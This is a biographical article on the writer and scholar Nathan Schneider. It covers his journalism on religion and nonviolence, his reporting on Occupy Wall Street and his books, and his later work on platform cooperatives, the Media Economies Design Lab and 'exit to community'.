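# Nathan Schneider: from journalism to the Media Economies Design Lab

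## Who is Nathan Schneider, and what did he do as a journalist and editor before Occupy?

Nathan Schneider (born 1984) is an American writer and media scholar who has taught at the University of Colorado Boulder since 2015. He began as a reporter on religion and nonviolent protest, and became known for covering Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality. He then began to advocate for cooperatives, which are businesses owned and governed by their members, such as workers or customers, normally with one vote each. At Boulder he founded the Media Economies Design Lab. Much of his academic work is about online governance, meaning how the people who share an online service or community make and enforce its rules and settle disputes, and who among them has the power to do so. In 2025 and 2026 he also wrote about how people might govern artificial intelligence collectively.

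### Religious studies and first jobs

Schneider studied religion, earning a bachelor's degree from Brown University in 2006 and a master's from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2008. The thesis titles in his *Curriculum vitae* show an early interest in how religion and biology relate. The first thesis was about public performance in the controversies over evolution, and the second was titled "What Happens to Religion When It Is Biologized?" He entered journalism in a technical role, as an assistant web producer at The New York Times from June 2008 to January 2009.

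In 2008 he also joined the Social Science Research Council, a New York nonprofit that supports academic research, and worked there as a project coordinator until 2015. He interviewed scholars for The Immanent Frame, the council's online forum on religion and public life. The forum's *Nathan Schneider* page lists interviews with Mark Juergensmeyer on "cosmic war," the anthropologist Mayfair Yang on China, Kathryn Lofton on Oprah Winfrey as a religious figure, and Charles Villa-Vicencio, who had directed research for South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

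The council also published Schneider and Braunstein's *The New Landscape of the Religion Blogosphere* (2010), a survey of nearly 100 religion blogs. Schneider wrote all of it except the chapter on academics. He was wary of the claim that blogging had made public debate more equal. About two-thirds of bloggers were men and 70% had college degrees, which to him looked much like the old establishment. Summarizing a 2004 analysis by Andrew Baoill, he wrote that blogs gather in clusters under "their particular barons," and that although anyone can start one, few find many readers. A decade later he made the comparison with feudalism central to his own theory of online communities.

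Schneider was also an editor at Killing the Buddha, an online magazine of religion, culture and politics, from 2008 to 2011, and wrote for its blog. The Revealer, a review of religion and media, mentioned one of his pieces there, which compared Al Qaeda's recruitment imagery with the "Full Armor of God" imagery of Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary.

### Waging Nonviolence

Around the end of 2008, Schneider posted an essay, *Can Nonviolence Govern?*, on his blog from Chiapas, in southern Mexico, where the Zapatista rebels had turned from arms to mostly peaceful methods. He asked why people recommend nonviolence to the weak and excuse the powerful from it. Senator John McCain, he noted, had praised a book on nonviolent resistance and then campaigned for president on military strength. Schneider thought governments could move some way toward nonviolence through diplomacy, prison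 reform and a smaller defense economy. His historical examples, such as the peaceful handover of the US presidency after the election of 1800 and the extension of the vote to women, show states giving up particular kinds of force without collapsing. None of them shows a state enforcing its laws without force, and Schneider himself called that prospect a matter of faith, though a reasonable one. The essay is an early sign that he cared about how people govern as well as how they protest.

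A few months later he had a place to write about the subject. Schneider's announcement, *Waging Nonviolence*, describes how he met Eric Stoner at a Mass in a private home, where they were the only guests under about 40 among a group of old Jesuits. Stoner introduced him to Bryan Farrell. All three were freelance journalists who ate together on Sunday evenings, and at one of those dinners they decided to start a blog. They published the first post on Waging Nonviolence in May 2009. It was about the DreamWorks studio's purchase of the rights to Martin Luther King's life story, and what Hollywood tends to do to a complicated political figure (Waging Nonviolence, 2014).

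The founders wanted to fill a practical gap, as Schneider knew of no single place on the web for news and commentary about nonviolence. The peace movement's periodicals came out every two or three months, while protests were going on somewhere every day. According to Peace News, a British publication that interviewed Stoner in 2018, the founders also wanted to report small victories, which activists often fail to notice. Stoner had worked in private intelligence for American corporations until a course on nonviolence changed his mind, Farrell had been active in environmental campaigns, and Schneider's interest was philosophical and religious. The site accordingly took both writers who favored nonviolence because it works and writers who favored it on religious or ethical grounds. Stoner thought there was unnecessary ignorance and animosity between the two groups.

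For the first few years, the three men wrote 80 to 90% of the site without pay. The first funding came after about two years and went to paying contributors. With this money, the site moved from breaking news and opinion toward longer reported articles. Its founders shifted from writing to editing, sometimes taking a new writer through many drafts. By its tenth anniversary, the site had more than 450 contributors in over 80 countries and had published some 3,500 articles, podcasts and videos (Waging Nonviolence, 2019). All of it was free to read, and most of it was free for other outlets to republish.

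The site remained short of money. In 2018 about 300 readers supplied 90% of its income and one small grant supplied the rest, and Stoner and Farrell, who then ran the site, still could not pay themselves a salary. In 2019 they began charging dues to peace organizations and university centers, which could then publish on their own pages with some help from the editors. By then Schneider had a smaller role. He was a founding editor until 2014 and has sat on the board since 2009. In a later post, *WNV FTW*, he credits the site's present health to the people who run it now.

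### The case for nonviolent action

Schneider's articles on the Gaza flotilla show how he argued. On May 31, 2010, Israeli soldiers boarded a group of ships that were trying to break Israel's blockade of Gaza, and killed at least nine activists. Some evidence, which Schneider thought inconclusive, suggested that passengers on the largest ship, the Mavi Marmara, had fought back. In an essay that another news site republished as Truthout's *Gaza, the Mavi Marmara and the Prospects of Fighting Back (Video)*, he assumed for the sake of argument that they had, and raised the awkward question of whether violence had worked. The Free Gaza Movement had been sailing peacefully since August 2008 and hardly anyone had noticed, but now the United Nations Security Council was issuing statements and Egypt was opening its side of the blockade.

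Schneider conceded that violence destroys things and draws attention, but he argued that the attention goes to the bloodshed, and that a resistance movement's job is to direct it to the injustice. In his view, the passengers would give the soldiers a partial justification by fighting, but if they held back, the same raid would discredit the force behind it. He also argued that since the 1940s, each armed effort by Palestinians and their Arab neighbors had helped Israel justify a heavier response.

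This is a good answer to anyone who equates attention with success, but it is weaker against the objection that disciplined, peaceful voyages had, by Schneider's own account, achieved almost nothing for the movement in nearly two years. He credited the world's sympathy to the flotilla's humanitarian purpose, but the earlier voyages had the same purpose, and the difference in 2010 was the deaths. He recommended more creative tactics without saying which. He also quoted a Palestinian boycott campaigner who held that international law permits armed struggle against an occupation. Schneider replied with an argument about consequences and did not address the legal claim.

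The argument from consequences owed something to Gene Sharp, the American theorist whose handbooks on nonviolent struggle had circulated among opposition movements for decades. Schneider interviewed Sharp in February 2011, just after protests brought down Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak. In the interview, published in The Immanent Frame as *The science of people power*, Sharp explained the method without any appeal to conscience. He said that a dictatorship has the troops and the weapons, so fighting it with weapons is stupid. People can instead do what the regime forbids or stop doing what it requires, and a regime is in deep trouble once its subjects no longer fear it. Schneider asked more than once whether religion mattered, but Sharp thought that what counts is what people do, whatever they believe.

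Schneider never gave up the moral argument for nonviolence. In a 2013 interview, Buddhist Peace Fellowship's *Nonviolence is the Only Means of Struggle Worthy of a Better World*, he put it first, saying that if utopia came in his lifetime, he would want to tell his children that people had reached it nonviolently. He then turned to evidence, saying, without citing figures, that nonviolent movements have succeeded more often than armed ones and have more often led to democracy. He admitted that nonviolent struggle is slow and hard, which he blamed on how little societies spend on training people for it. In another part of the conversation, Buddhist Peace Fellowship's *The Tradition of Nonviolence is Inseparable from Power*, he rejected the idea that nonviolence means doing without power. He said ordinary people have power over unjust institutions because those institutions need their consent,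 and they use that power by withdrawing it.

### Following the Templeton money

Schneider also covered religion, and his biggest investigation before Occupy was about who funds the study of it. The investor John Templeton set up the John Templeton Foundation in the 1980s to support work on its "Big Questions," many of which lie between science and religion. By 2010 it was giving away about $70 million a year. Schneider called the foundation the biggest science-and-religion story in 25 years. In The Revealer's *Biggest Science-and-Religion Story of the Last Quarter-Century* (2010), he suggested that nobody had written about it in depth because most people who knew the field either hoped for a grant or refused on principle to take one.

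The Nation ran his article in June 2010, and Type Investigations, the fund that supported the research, now hosts it as *God, Science, Philanthropy* (2010). Schneider found that the Templeton Foundation could create academic fields almost from nothing. Before it began paying for research on forgiveness in 1997, psychology journals carried fewer than 50 articles a year on the subject; in 2008 they carried nearly 250. A handful of medical schools taught courses on religion in the early 1990s, and by 2010 three-quarters had added spirituality to the curriculum, according to a doctor at an institute that Templeton funded. These figures suggest real influence, though they don't show how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

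It was harder to tell whether the money corrupted science. Harry Kroto, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought it endangered the credibility of the whole scientific community, and in 2007 he and ten other fellows of the Royal Society had persuaded the society not to accept it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who had taken grants, said there was "no coercion, no corruption." A journalist working for the foundation's atheist critics had found that more than half of the last dozen winners of its annual prize had ties to it beforehand, which is evidence of favoritism in awarding honors. Schneider's article gives no case of the foundation changing a research result, and it gives some evidence against such interference, since the foundation had announced a major study's finding that praying for patients did nothing for their health.

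Schneider was more uneasy about the foundation's politics. The founder had died in 2008, and his son Jack now led the foundation alone. Jack and his wife had given more than $1 million to the campaign against same-sex marriage in California, though by most accounts he kept his own causes separate from the foundation's. But the foundation itself had given more than $1 million to the conservative Heritage Foundation between 2005 and 2008 and had yet to fund a think tank on the left. It had also never started work on voluntary family planning, one of six causes the founder had written into its charter.

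Schneider judged the foundation less harshly than readers of a left-wing magazine might have expected. He thought it was well placed to make religious and business conservatives answer to good evidence, provided it stood up for unwelcome findings. But it bothered him at the end that so much thinking about the loftiest subjects had come to depend on the late-life dreams of one eccentric investor. Critics of the foundation still welcomed the piece. The biologist Jerry Coyne recommended it to anyone interested in the "nefarious" foundation in *The Nation report on Templeton* (2010), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, though he admitted he had barely skimmed it. Rod Dreher, a conservative columnist who had gone to work for Templeton, wrote on Beliefnet that it made him smile to see himself and his boss described as "hardened partisans," since he doubted they had ever talked politics. He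 also called Schneider a very good writer.

### *God in Proof*

The foundation appears again in Schneider's first book, *God in Proof*, which the University of California Press published in June 2013. The book is a history of attempts to prove or disprove that God exists, from the ancient Greeks through medieval Muslims, Jews and Christians to arguments on the internet, interwoven with memoir. It came out after Occupy but grew from his earlier work on religion and from his own life. His parents were secular, and he converted to Catholicism at 18.

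According to Full Stop's review, *God in Proof*, the question of what role these proofs play in human life holds the book together. One early chapter discusses a novel by Ibn Tufayl, a twelfth-century Muslim philosopher, about a boy alone on an island who has never met another human being and works out by reason that God exists. The story appealed to Schneider as a young man because it suggested that a person could pursue proof free of society and its stale dogmas. Later he grew more interested in the society. In writing about the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, for instance, he explains the modern ontological proof, which tries to get from the idea of God to God's existence. (Very roughly, a greatest possible being would have to exist in every possible world, so if such a being is possible at all, it exists in this one. Most of the dispute is over whether such a being is possible.)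 But he also describes the professional society that Christian philosophers founded, and the Templeton grants that helped make such subjects respectable again.

Among popular arguments for God's existence, Schneider found what he called the proof industry. Ray Comfort, an evangelist who became briefly famous for a video presenting the banana as evidence of design, told him more or less openly that arguments were a way to keep intellectual types listening until the talk could turn to their souls. Schneider thought there was more to proofs than this. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *God in Proof*, he was interested in the Latin root *probare*, which has more to do with testing and probing than with settling a dispute. He came to think that believers and atheists who want certainty are often closer to each other than either would like.

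That approach makes him a fair guide to people he disagrees with, but he doesn't say whether any of the proofs works. Full Stop's critic concluded that the proofs may reveal more about the people who make them than about God. The Jesuit William Rehg, in America magazine, saw a hint that the activity of proving, though it never reaches a conclusion, is itself an opening toward the divine. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *God in Proof by Nathan Schneider* praised the history as comprehensive except for its near-total omission of women, which Schneider admits in the book.

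## How did he report Occupy Wall Street, and what does "Thank You, Anarchy" argue?

Occupy Wall Street began on September 17, 2011, when perhaps 2,000 people answered a call to protest in New York's financial district. Some of them camped in nearby Zuccotti Park, which they called Liberty Plaza. The protesters objected to the concentration of wealth and the power of corporate money in politics. Similar camps soon appeared in dozens of other cities, and police cleared the New York camp in mid-November.

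### Finding the planners

Schneider had spent the first months of 2011 writing about the uprisings in the Arab world. He wanted to know who had organized them and how, and he doubted the American experts who attributed them entirely to food prices and Twitter. So he looked for a protest he could follow from the planning stage. He found a coalition of mostly middle-aged activists who meant to occupy Freedom Plaza in Washington, D.C., from October 6, and at one of their meetings he heard about a similar plan for Wall Street. Adbusters, an anticonsumerist magazine, had called for the Wall Street occupation on July 13, providing a date and a poster but almost no logistics.

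In New York, a group called the NYC General Assembly did the practical work. Schneider first attended on August 13, when about sixty people sat in a circle in Tompkins Square Park. He describes the evening in *Some Assembly Required*, his article in the February 2012 issue of Harper's. The anthropologist David Graeber, who was helping to run the meeting, opened it by barring police and reporters. Schneider raised his hand, said he was a journalist, and promised not to take photographs. After half an hour of questions and argument, the group agreed by consensus to let him stay.

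This gave him a story few others had. The early reports, most of them online, discussed Adbusters and the hacker collective Anonymous but hardly mentioned the assembly, whose members were the people most likely to turn up. A writer for the right-wing site WorldNetDaily falsely claimed that the financier George Soros was behind it all.

Schneider published his running coverage at Waging Nonviolence, the site he had co-founded. A few days before the occupation, in *Who will occupy Wall Street on September 17*, he reported when and where the assembly would convene. The Nation then ran his *Occupy Wall Street: FAQ*. Ezra Klein of The Washington Post called it "the single best place to start," according to a roundup that ENEWSPF (2011) republished. In a discussion on The New York Times opinion page, Schneider stressed the power of a sustained occupation and warned about disorganized civil disobedience.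 His article "From Occupy Wall Street to Occupy Everywhere" led The Nation's October 31 issue. By then, he wrote in *Occupying Memory*, everyone with a notebook or a camera seemed to be covering the movement, and he was spending less time at the occupations and more going through his notes.

Those notes became *Thank You, Anarchy: Notes from the Occupy Apocalypse*. The University of California Press published it on September 17, 2013, two years to the day after the occupation began. Its four parts follow the seasons, from the summer of planning to the first anniversary.

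### The general assembly

The first part covers the planning and the general assembly, the open meeting where participants made decisions. They worked by consensus, which *The Anarchism of Occupy Wall Street*, a scholarly article, traces to Quaker practice and then to anarchists in the antiglobalization movement. Facilitators kept a list of people waiting to speak, called the stack, and tried to turn what they heard into proposals. Listeners wiggled their fingers upward if they approved and downward if they didn't. One person could block a proposal. On August 13, Alexa O'Brien, the founder of an online campaign called U.S. Day of Rage, blocked a suggestion to meet on a picket line with striking Verizon workers because she wanted to appeal to the right as well as the left. In larger crowds, people near the speaker repeated each short phrase for those farther back, a practice called the "people's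 microphone." Once the occupation had begun, the assembly usually met at 7 p.m., and *The General Assembly*, by Writers for the 99%, puts attendance on some evenings in the thousands.

On August 20, Schneider saw how badly this could go. Georgia Sagri, a performance artist, objected to the website that a volunteer named Drew Hornbein was building for the group. Hornbein apologized and eventually walked out of the circle. Sagri held the floor for hours, reading proposals for the site from her phone and insisting that the assembly approve each one. Schneider went home after three and a half hours.

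He still came to defend the assembly. He thought it often served less to make decisions than to let people hear one another, so that committees could then act on their own, knowing what the rest thought. By September 10 the committees were doing most of the work, and the assembly passed a series of decisions in one night. This explains how people who agreed on so little could organize an occupation. But it also means that the assembly depended on smaller groups whose members had come to trust one another over six weeks of arguing. Some people later accused these planners of being a secret leadership. Schneider saw only that trust, though someone who arrived in October didn't share it and might well have found it hard to tell the difference.

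The planners also dropped Adbusters' idea of making one demand. Schneider gave it up reluctantly, persuaded by Gene Sharp's advice that a movement should not make a demand until it has the power to compel acceptance. On September 23 the assembly approved a working draft of its Principles of Solidarity. In book excerpts published by Alternet, Schneider complains that the critics who kept asking for demands ignored this draft. He describes the principles as "all matters of method," which is nearly right, but one of them, that education is a human right, sounds close to a demand.

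The second part of the book covers the movement from its growth in October through the eviction and the winter. Activist lawyers tried to defend the camps as free speech under the First Amendment. Schneider thought this defense might not be honest, since the planners had expected to break the law and be arrested. On the first night, the police were ready to clear the park but received an order to stand down. On October 14, when the city wanted everyone out of the park to clean it, thousands of people arrived before dawn and stood in the way. A month later, the police came in the middle of the night without warning, and a judge upheld the eviction. In Schneider's account, numbers and surprise decided each of these confrontations, and legal argument had little effect.

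### Diversity of tactics

A chapter called "Diversity of Tactics" opens the third part. The phrase dates from the protests against global trade institutions between 1999 and 2001, where activists used it to keep a truce between those committed to nonviolence and those who weren't. George Lakey, an activist and author, took it to mean that some protesters might damage property or fight back against the police while others kept to nonviolent guidelines. Occupy's Direct Action Committee included it in the rules for marches, along with a request that people consider how their actions might affect the whole group.

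In October 2011 Schneider tried to give the phrase a better meaning. In *What 'diversity of tactics' really means for Occupy Wall Street*, he argued that it could simply describe small groups acting on their own toward a common goal, and that the occupiers had in practice stayed nonviolent. He thought this approach worked because police commanders plan ahead, and officers overreact when some marchers depart from the plan. The press then shows peaceful people being hurt, he argued, and the movement grows. His first example was September 24, when police arrested nearly 100 people near Union Square after marchers disagreed about the route, and an officer's use of pepper spray became notorious. His second was a week later, when police arrested about 700 people on the Brooklyn Bridge after hundreds had spilled from the walkway onto the road.

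Schneider had earlier wanted orderly civil disobedience like the lunch-counter sit-ins, but now conceded that "the chaotic stuff seems to work." Part of the reason was that Black students in the segregated South could break the very law they opposed by sitting down, whereas nobody in Zuccotti Park could break a campaign finance law. He still wanted the movement to remain nonviolent, and cited Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock's finding that a violent minority slightly lowers a movement's chance of success and greatly reduces public participation.

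Two incidents in the first month are weak evidence for a theory of policing. One reader replied that New York's police had not yet made an all-out assault on the camp, so nobody knew whether the arrangement would hold. The reader also predicted that people who wanted street fights would gain influence as the weather got colder and the camp shrank. Schneider himself later said that protesters win public sympathy the first couple of times the police beat them, but that the police win after that.

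By January he sounded more like the skeptical reader. On January 28, 2012, protesters in Oakland tried to take over a vacant convention center, and police used tear gas while some protesters reportedly threw rocks. Schneider then wrote, in *This may not be a peaceful protest*, that under New York's guidelines nobody on a march could assume that the others would stay nonviolent, and that many participants did not know this. He based the post partly on a teach-in by members of the Direct Action group, who answered angrily in the comments. They said that he had misrepresented them, that nearly all their actions had been nonviolent, and that people must be free to choose their own tactics. One of them added that straight white men should not tell others what makes them safe. Another commenter wrote that people had thrown things at the police and run away, leaving the rest to face batons and pepper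 spray. The policy's defenders had no good answer to that, because they argued from free choice and the people who got hurt had not chosen the risk.

Schneider found a more hopeful response in the + Brigades, whose founding he covered for The Nation and summarized in *A real diversity of tactics*. Natasha Singh and Amin Husain, two of the earliest organizers, thought the movement lacked imagination and should add new tactics instead of condemning the ones people disliked. In March 2012 the police broke up a six-month reunion at Zuccotti Park, and an occupation then took hold at Union Square. One night there, a crowd charged the police barricades and collapsed just short of them in what Schneider calls a "cuddle puddle."

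### What the apocalypse achieved

The last part of the book reaches the first anniversary and ends with reflections on how to carry the movement's ideals into other work. Schneider uses "apocalypse" to mean more than a catastrophe. The word comes from the Greek for lifting a veil, and John L. Murphy, reviewing the book in *Lifting the Tent Flap* (2013), explains it as a revelation after which there is no going back. On his page for the book, Schneider also writes that the occupiers, by acting toward the end of the world as we know it, caused a rupture that shook millions of people out of "a failed tedium" and into imagining and fighting for something better.

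His main claim about what Occupy achieved is that it changed what people thought possible and turned many who had merely been interested in social change into people committed to it. In a 2013 interview with Malcolm Harris of The New Inquiry, he said that people who call Occupy a failure usually measure it against hopes that Occupy gave them. For example, the movement failed to get a tax on financial transactions, but few people had been talking about such a tax before Occupy. He also credited its networks with contributing to smaller victories, such as strikes at Walmart warehouses and city council resolutions against unlimited political spending.

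Assemblies spread around the country, as the planners had hoped. It is harder to know how Occupy affected the millions, because Schneider mostly followed determined organizers, who are the most likely to say the movement changed their lives. He also doesn't work out how much Occupy contributed to the smaller victories.

Schneider is frank about Occupy's failures. He writes that the camps alone posed little threat to the corporate elite, and that meetings often made no progress after the occupiers lost the park. He told Harris that committees had mismanaged money and that the movement had alienated groups that might have sustained it. When the rapper Jay-Z tried to sell "Occupy All Streets" shirts in 2011, occupiers attacked him for trying to profit from the movement. Schneider later wondered whether a compromise might have helped build a more multiracial movement. He also thought that with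 nobody in charge, everyone could imagine being at the center, and that some of what passed for anarchism was really individualism. In his view, the stubborn radicalism that made Occupy possible also caused some of its worst problems.

### Reporter or protester?

The New York Observer wrote of Schneider's coverage in the early days of the occupation, "Objective journalism, this is not." Two years later, the line appeared among the praise on the back cover of his book. Brian Lehrer, a host at the New York radio station WNYC, opened an interview by asking Schneider whether he was really a reporter or a protester. Schneider thought the tone was accusing, and he stuttered. WNYC lists an appearance by him on October 3, 2011.

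He took part in the movement himself. He helped start a group called Occupy Catholics and a petition for writers who supported the movement, and he built the petition's first website. The first issue of The Occupied Wall Street Journal, a newspaper that supporters produced, carried a version of his FAQ. At a planning retreat for the Washington occupation, the organizers told him that he wasn't there just to report, and he gave in fairly quickly.

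His defense to Harris was mostly practical. He usually kept quiet in meetings because it is hard to take notes and participate at the same time, and because people talk less freely to someone who may oppose them in the next argument. He saw journalism as balancing relationships to power. He chose to deal with the power inside the movement, and organizers trusted him and let him in. He did not try to do the same with the police and was glad that other reporters did.

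The assembly would probably not have admitted a reporter it distrusted, so the method produced knowledge that was hard to get any other way, but it also narrowed his view. Schneider said there was "so, so much that I missed," even within the movement. One of the book's few exchanges with the other side takes place on a subway platform, where a police officer tells him that society would fall apart without rules and order. He doesn't pursue this, and decides that her uniform has kept her from the bliss of the park. Being half a participant also caused him trouble in January 2012. He had gone to the teach-in without planning to write about it, so he had no exact quotes when the speakers accused him of distorting what they said.

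### The reviews

Critics disagreed about how well the book conveyed Occupy to people who hadn't taken part. Publishers Weekly called it "riveting, yet sometimes frustrating," found some of Schneider's answers to criticism of the movement unconvincing, and suspected that readers needed to have been there. Elizabeth Reavey (2014), writing in the Jesuit magazine America, had followed Occupy as a spectator. She had cheered it on for a few weeks, then begun to doubt that it could get anything done. She changed her mind as she read the book, and came to see the movement's process as its accomplishment. In Al Jazeera America, Nick Pinto praised Schneider for conveying both the euphoria in the square and the frustration after the eviction.

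Adam Kirsch, in the Barnes & Noble Review, also saw that Schneider located Occupy's significance in the process of occupying, but he thought much less of the idea. He concluded that the book made the movement look like "a long, earnest holiday from reality, including the reality of politics." In a reply, *A Holiday from Politics?*, Schneider called this utterly false. He saw Occupy as a break from a corrupt system and a return to real politics, meaning the needs of people's own communities, but he admitted that he must not have been clear enough. The two men disagree mainly about whether an assembly that passes no laws is doing politics. Kirsch's doubt is fair to raise about a movement that chose to wait until it was stronger before making demands, and then lost the park it was occupying.

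Jonah Raskin, a veteran of the radical groups of the 1960s and 1970s, wrote in Truthout that Schneider defends Occupy "up and down the line" and also criticizes it step by step. But Raskin had no patience with a line near the end of the book about revolution being closer than it seems. He had heard the same words many times in his youth and had said them himself.

### Hashtags and assemblies

Schneider had early reason to doubt the value of online attention. In June 2011, a month before Adbusters' call, a group linked to Anonymous tried to occupy Zuccotti Park. Its videos had drawn hundreds of thousands of views, but only sixteen people came, four of whom intended to stay. Adbusters' call also spread quickly online, but in Schneider's view it was "still just a hashtag" until the General Assembly began meeting in August. Once the camp existed, news of it spread around the world on social media,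 and in his FAQ that September he expected the formal discussion of demands to move online soon.

By 2013 he was thinking more about what happens after a protest's initial excitement. He told Harris that spontaneous groups had been good at breaking the status quo, in Paris in 1968 and in Cairo in 2011, but that better organized groups then took over, labor unions in France and the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt. No stronger organization stepped in to sustain Occupy nationally, and many of its veterans went to work with small local groups. He also worried that people were too ready to trust internet companies that might sell them a harmless imitation of revolution. He concluded that social media had spread the protest without carrying its direct democracy into any lasting organization. He was still working on that problem a decade later in *Governable Spaces*, his 2024 book on democracy in online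 life.

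## How did a reporter come to found a university lab, and what has it built?

Occupy left Schneider wondering what online networks would need before a movement could govern itself through them. In the years after the camps closed, he spent more time with people building businesses and other institutions. In 2015 he profiled one of them, the Catalan activist Enric Duran, for Vice. Duran had borrowed about half a million euros from banks with no intention of repaying it, given the money to political causes and gone into hiding. He had also helped found a network of cooperatives in Catalonia.

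### Platform cooperativism

That November, Schneider and the media scholar Trebor Scholz organized a two-day conference on platform cooperativism at the New School in New York. Scholz had coined the term for the idea that the people who depend on online platforms should own and govern them. Drivers, for instance, could own the app that finds them passengers and vote on how much of each fare it keeps. According to *The Study of Negative Space* (2025), the commentary Schneider wrote for his doctorate, more than 1,000 people came, and many of them were already trying to build such platforms.

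The conference led to *Ours to Hack and to Own* (2016), a book of short essays that he and Scholz edited. Its contributors include scholars such as Yochai Benkler and Juliet Schor and activists such as Astra Taylor. The book wasn't aimed at academics, but scholars have cited it over 500 times, more than anything else Schneider has published. His own book, *Everything for Everyone* (2018), draws on his reporting to introduce the cooperative movement to general readers. After it came out, Schneider co-founded Start.coop, a program that helps people start cooperatives and has supported dozens of founders.

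Soon after the conference, he also built the Internet of Ownership, an online directory of projects in the new movement. Other scholars used it in their research. But in deciding what to list, Schneider found it so hard to separate platform cooperatives from other organizations that he began to rely less on the term.

The idea has spread further than the businesses based on it. Hundreds of projects have gathered under the label, and almost 3,000 works on Google Scholar use it. But Schneider writes that a large portion of the early ventures, for which people often risked their livelihoods and reputations, never gained lasting traction. He says that he and other advocates, who had less to lose, "had over-promised." They had put so much effort into describing a cooperative internet that they didn't understand the barriers well enough or warn people about them. One barrier was money, because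 most investors in new technology companies expect control and a profitable sale, which a cooperative can rarely offer.

This is an unusually direct admission from someone who helped start a movement. But he doesn't say how many failed, and most startups fail, so his account can't settle whether platform cooperatives do worse than their conventional rivals.

### From visiting teacher to associate professor

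Schneider had joined the media studies department at Boulder a few months before the conference, without a doctorate. He lists his posts there as visiting assistant professor from 2015 to 2016, scholar in residence from 2016 to 2018, and assistant professor from 2018. He then took up a colleague's suggestion to pursue a PhD by published work, in which a candidate submits existing publications with a commentary that ties them together. He completed it at the University of Westminster in London in 2025. The university's regents in Colorado approved his tenure as an associate professor on June 4, 2025, effective August 14, according to CU Connections' *Tenure list* (2025).

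In the commentary, Schneider describes his subject as "negative space," the artists' term for the empty area around an object. He means the fairer arrangements that could exist in media and the economy but don't. To study them, he starts with people who are trying to build something, finds out what stops them, and asks whether the obstacle has to be there. For example, he reminds founders that people invented venture capital, the usual source of money for technology startups, and could invent another source.

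Schneider's best historical example is Louis Kelso, the lawyer who devised the employee stock ownership plan. Millions of Americans have become part owners of their workplaces through such plans. Kelso also wanted customers to be able to acquire shares in the businesses they use, and Schneider thinks this might suit online platforms better than employee ownership. The example shows that an odd idea about ownership can become ordinary, especially with help from the law. But Schneider chose it knowing that it had worked, so it offers little help in predicting which of today's proposals will. He knows that his ideas could drift away from reality, and his main safeguard is to try them out with people who need them.

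He still works much as he did when he was embedded with Occupy. His 2020 study of employee ownership in journalism began with questions that came up while he was advising a journalist-owned news organization. He read the older research, updated it with news reports and business records, and interviewed people at organizations that nobody had documented well. He then turned his notes into a database for activists.

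Schneider acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. He has no training in a standard method such as ethnography or statistical analysis, and he can do research only in English. He worries that he draws on other people's careful empirical work without giving back anything as rigorous. His contacts also reflect his own privileges, and he may not hear from people he should. He feels that his accountability to the people he wants to serve "has drifted" since he became a professor in an affluent city, and he doesn't yet know how to correct this.

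The most important problem in judging Schneider's conclusions is that he meets a great many people who want cooperatives to succeed. He advises cooperatives and sits on the boards of organizations that support them, and he also writes about them. His cases show that an arrangement can work somewhere, but not how often it does, and he says he uses such material mainly to illustrate a theory.

### The lab

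The first event listed in the *History* of the Media Economies Design Lab (MEDLab) is a workshop on August 24, 2018, for the founders of the Colorado Sun, a news site started by former Denver Post journalists. MEDLab's first research fellow, Katy Fetters, joined that fall. The lab and a later fellow, Libby O'Neall, produced the Sun's public benefit report for 2021, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *media economies design lab* page. The Sun is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can commit to a public mission as well as profit.

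Until January 1, 2023, the lab was called the Media *Enterprise* Design Lab. The new name seems to reflect a shift in focus from business models to economies. In an older version of MEDLab's *About*, the future of media depends on "the kinds of business models we design today." The current version refers to economies instead, and the lab starts from the premise that economies are themselves media, because they shape how people interact and people can reshape them. Schneider had made a similar argument about ownership in a 2020 article, "Mediated Ownership." The new name also better fits the lab's work, which by then had expanded well beyond advising news companies.

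The lab had no full-time employee for more than six years, until Júlia Martins Rodrigues became its associate director in February 2025. The Siegel Family Endowment funded the position. MEDLab's *Meet our new associate director* describes her as an expert in cooperative law who was born and raised in Brazil, earned her doctorate in Italy, and serves on Colorado's employee ownership commission. She and Schneider had already published a study of cooperatives in the state's solar industry. MEDLab says they have since written a report on how US states could help finance shared ownership. The report addresses the lack of financing that had stopped many platform cooperatives. The lab also has student fellows and outside "community fellows," including the novelist Cadwell Turnbull and Jason Wiener, who runs a law firm.

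Schneider lists the Siegel grant as $300,000 in 2024, far more than the lab's early funding. The Brett Family Foundation gave $5,000 in 2018, and the university awarded a $112,219 seed grant in 2019. The National Science Foundation helped pay for Glickstein, Hornbein and Schneider's *Change Is in the Cards* (2024), a booklet on how open-source software projects change their governance.

Some of the money for Schneider's projects has come from blockchain organizations. Blockchains are shared digital records that many computers maintain without one central owner. The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web gave $50,000 in 2022, and the Ethereum Foundation gave $80,000 in 2023 for research into historical forms of self-government. These funders have an interest in the idea that software can spread power more widely. Schneider had questioned this idea in a 2019 article, arguing that attempts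 at decentralization keep producing new concentrations of power, such as charismatic founders' influence over blockchain projects. He now advises designers to include some central authority on purpose and make it accountable to the participants.

### Exit to community

The lab's best-known idea came from founders who liked cooperatives but couldn't start one. Some had already committed to another legal structure, and others were still working out what their product was and who wanted it. Schneider thought they could begin as ordinary startups and turn the company over to a community later.

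In startup finance, an "exit" is the event that lets early investors cash out, usually a sale to a larger company or a listing on the stock market. In The Internet of Ownership's *Startups Need a New Option* (2019), Schneider compares a startup to a hot potato that each group of investors buys to sell to the next. He proposes a third kind of exit, in which ownership passes to the people who rely on the company most. The new owners might be users, workers, customers or participating organizations, and could hold the company through a cooperative, a trust or digital tokens.

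He developed the idea during a fellowship from the Open Society Foundations and presented it in São Paulo and then at ETHDenver, a large conference on the Ethereum blockchain. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, spoke next and began to recommend the idea. The lab published a primer in August 2020, and that fall it ran a program for interested companies with Zebras Unite, a group that supports alternatives to venture capital. The legal scholar Morshed Mannan then worked with Schneider on the first academic article about the idea, *Exit To Community* (2021). They chose a law review because they hoped to encourage legal changes that would make such exits easier.

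Investors have reason to prefer the highest bidder, who will seldom be the users. In Noema's *Exit To Community*, Schneider responds by looking at the companies that investors call zombies. These may be profitable and popular, but they will never grow fast enough to attract a buyer, so they are worth very little to the people who funded them. A community might be able to afford one. This narrows the proposal a good deal, since the most powerful platforms are the least likely to be for sale on such terms.

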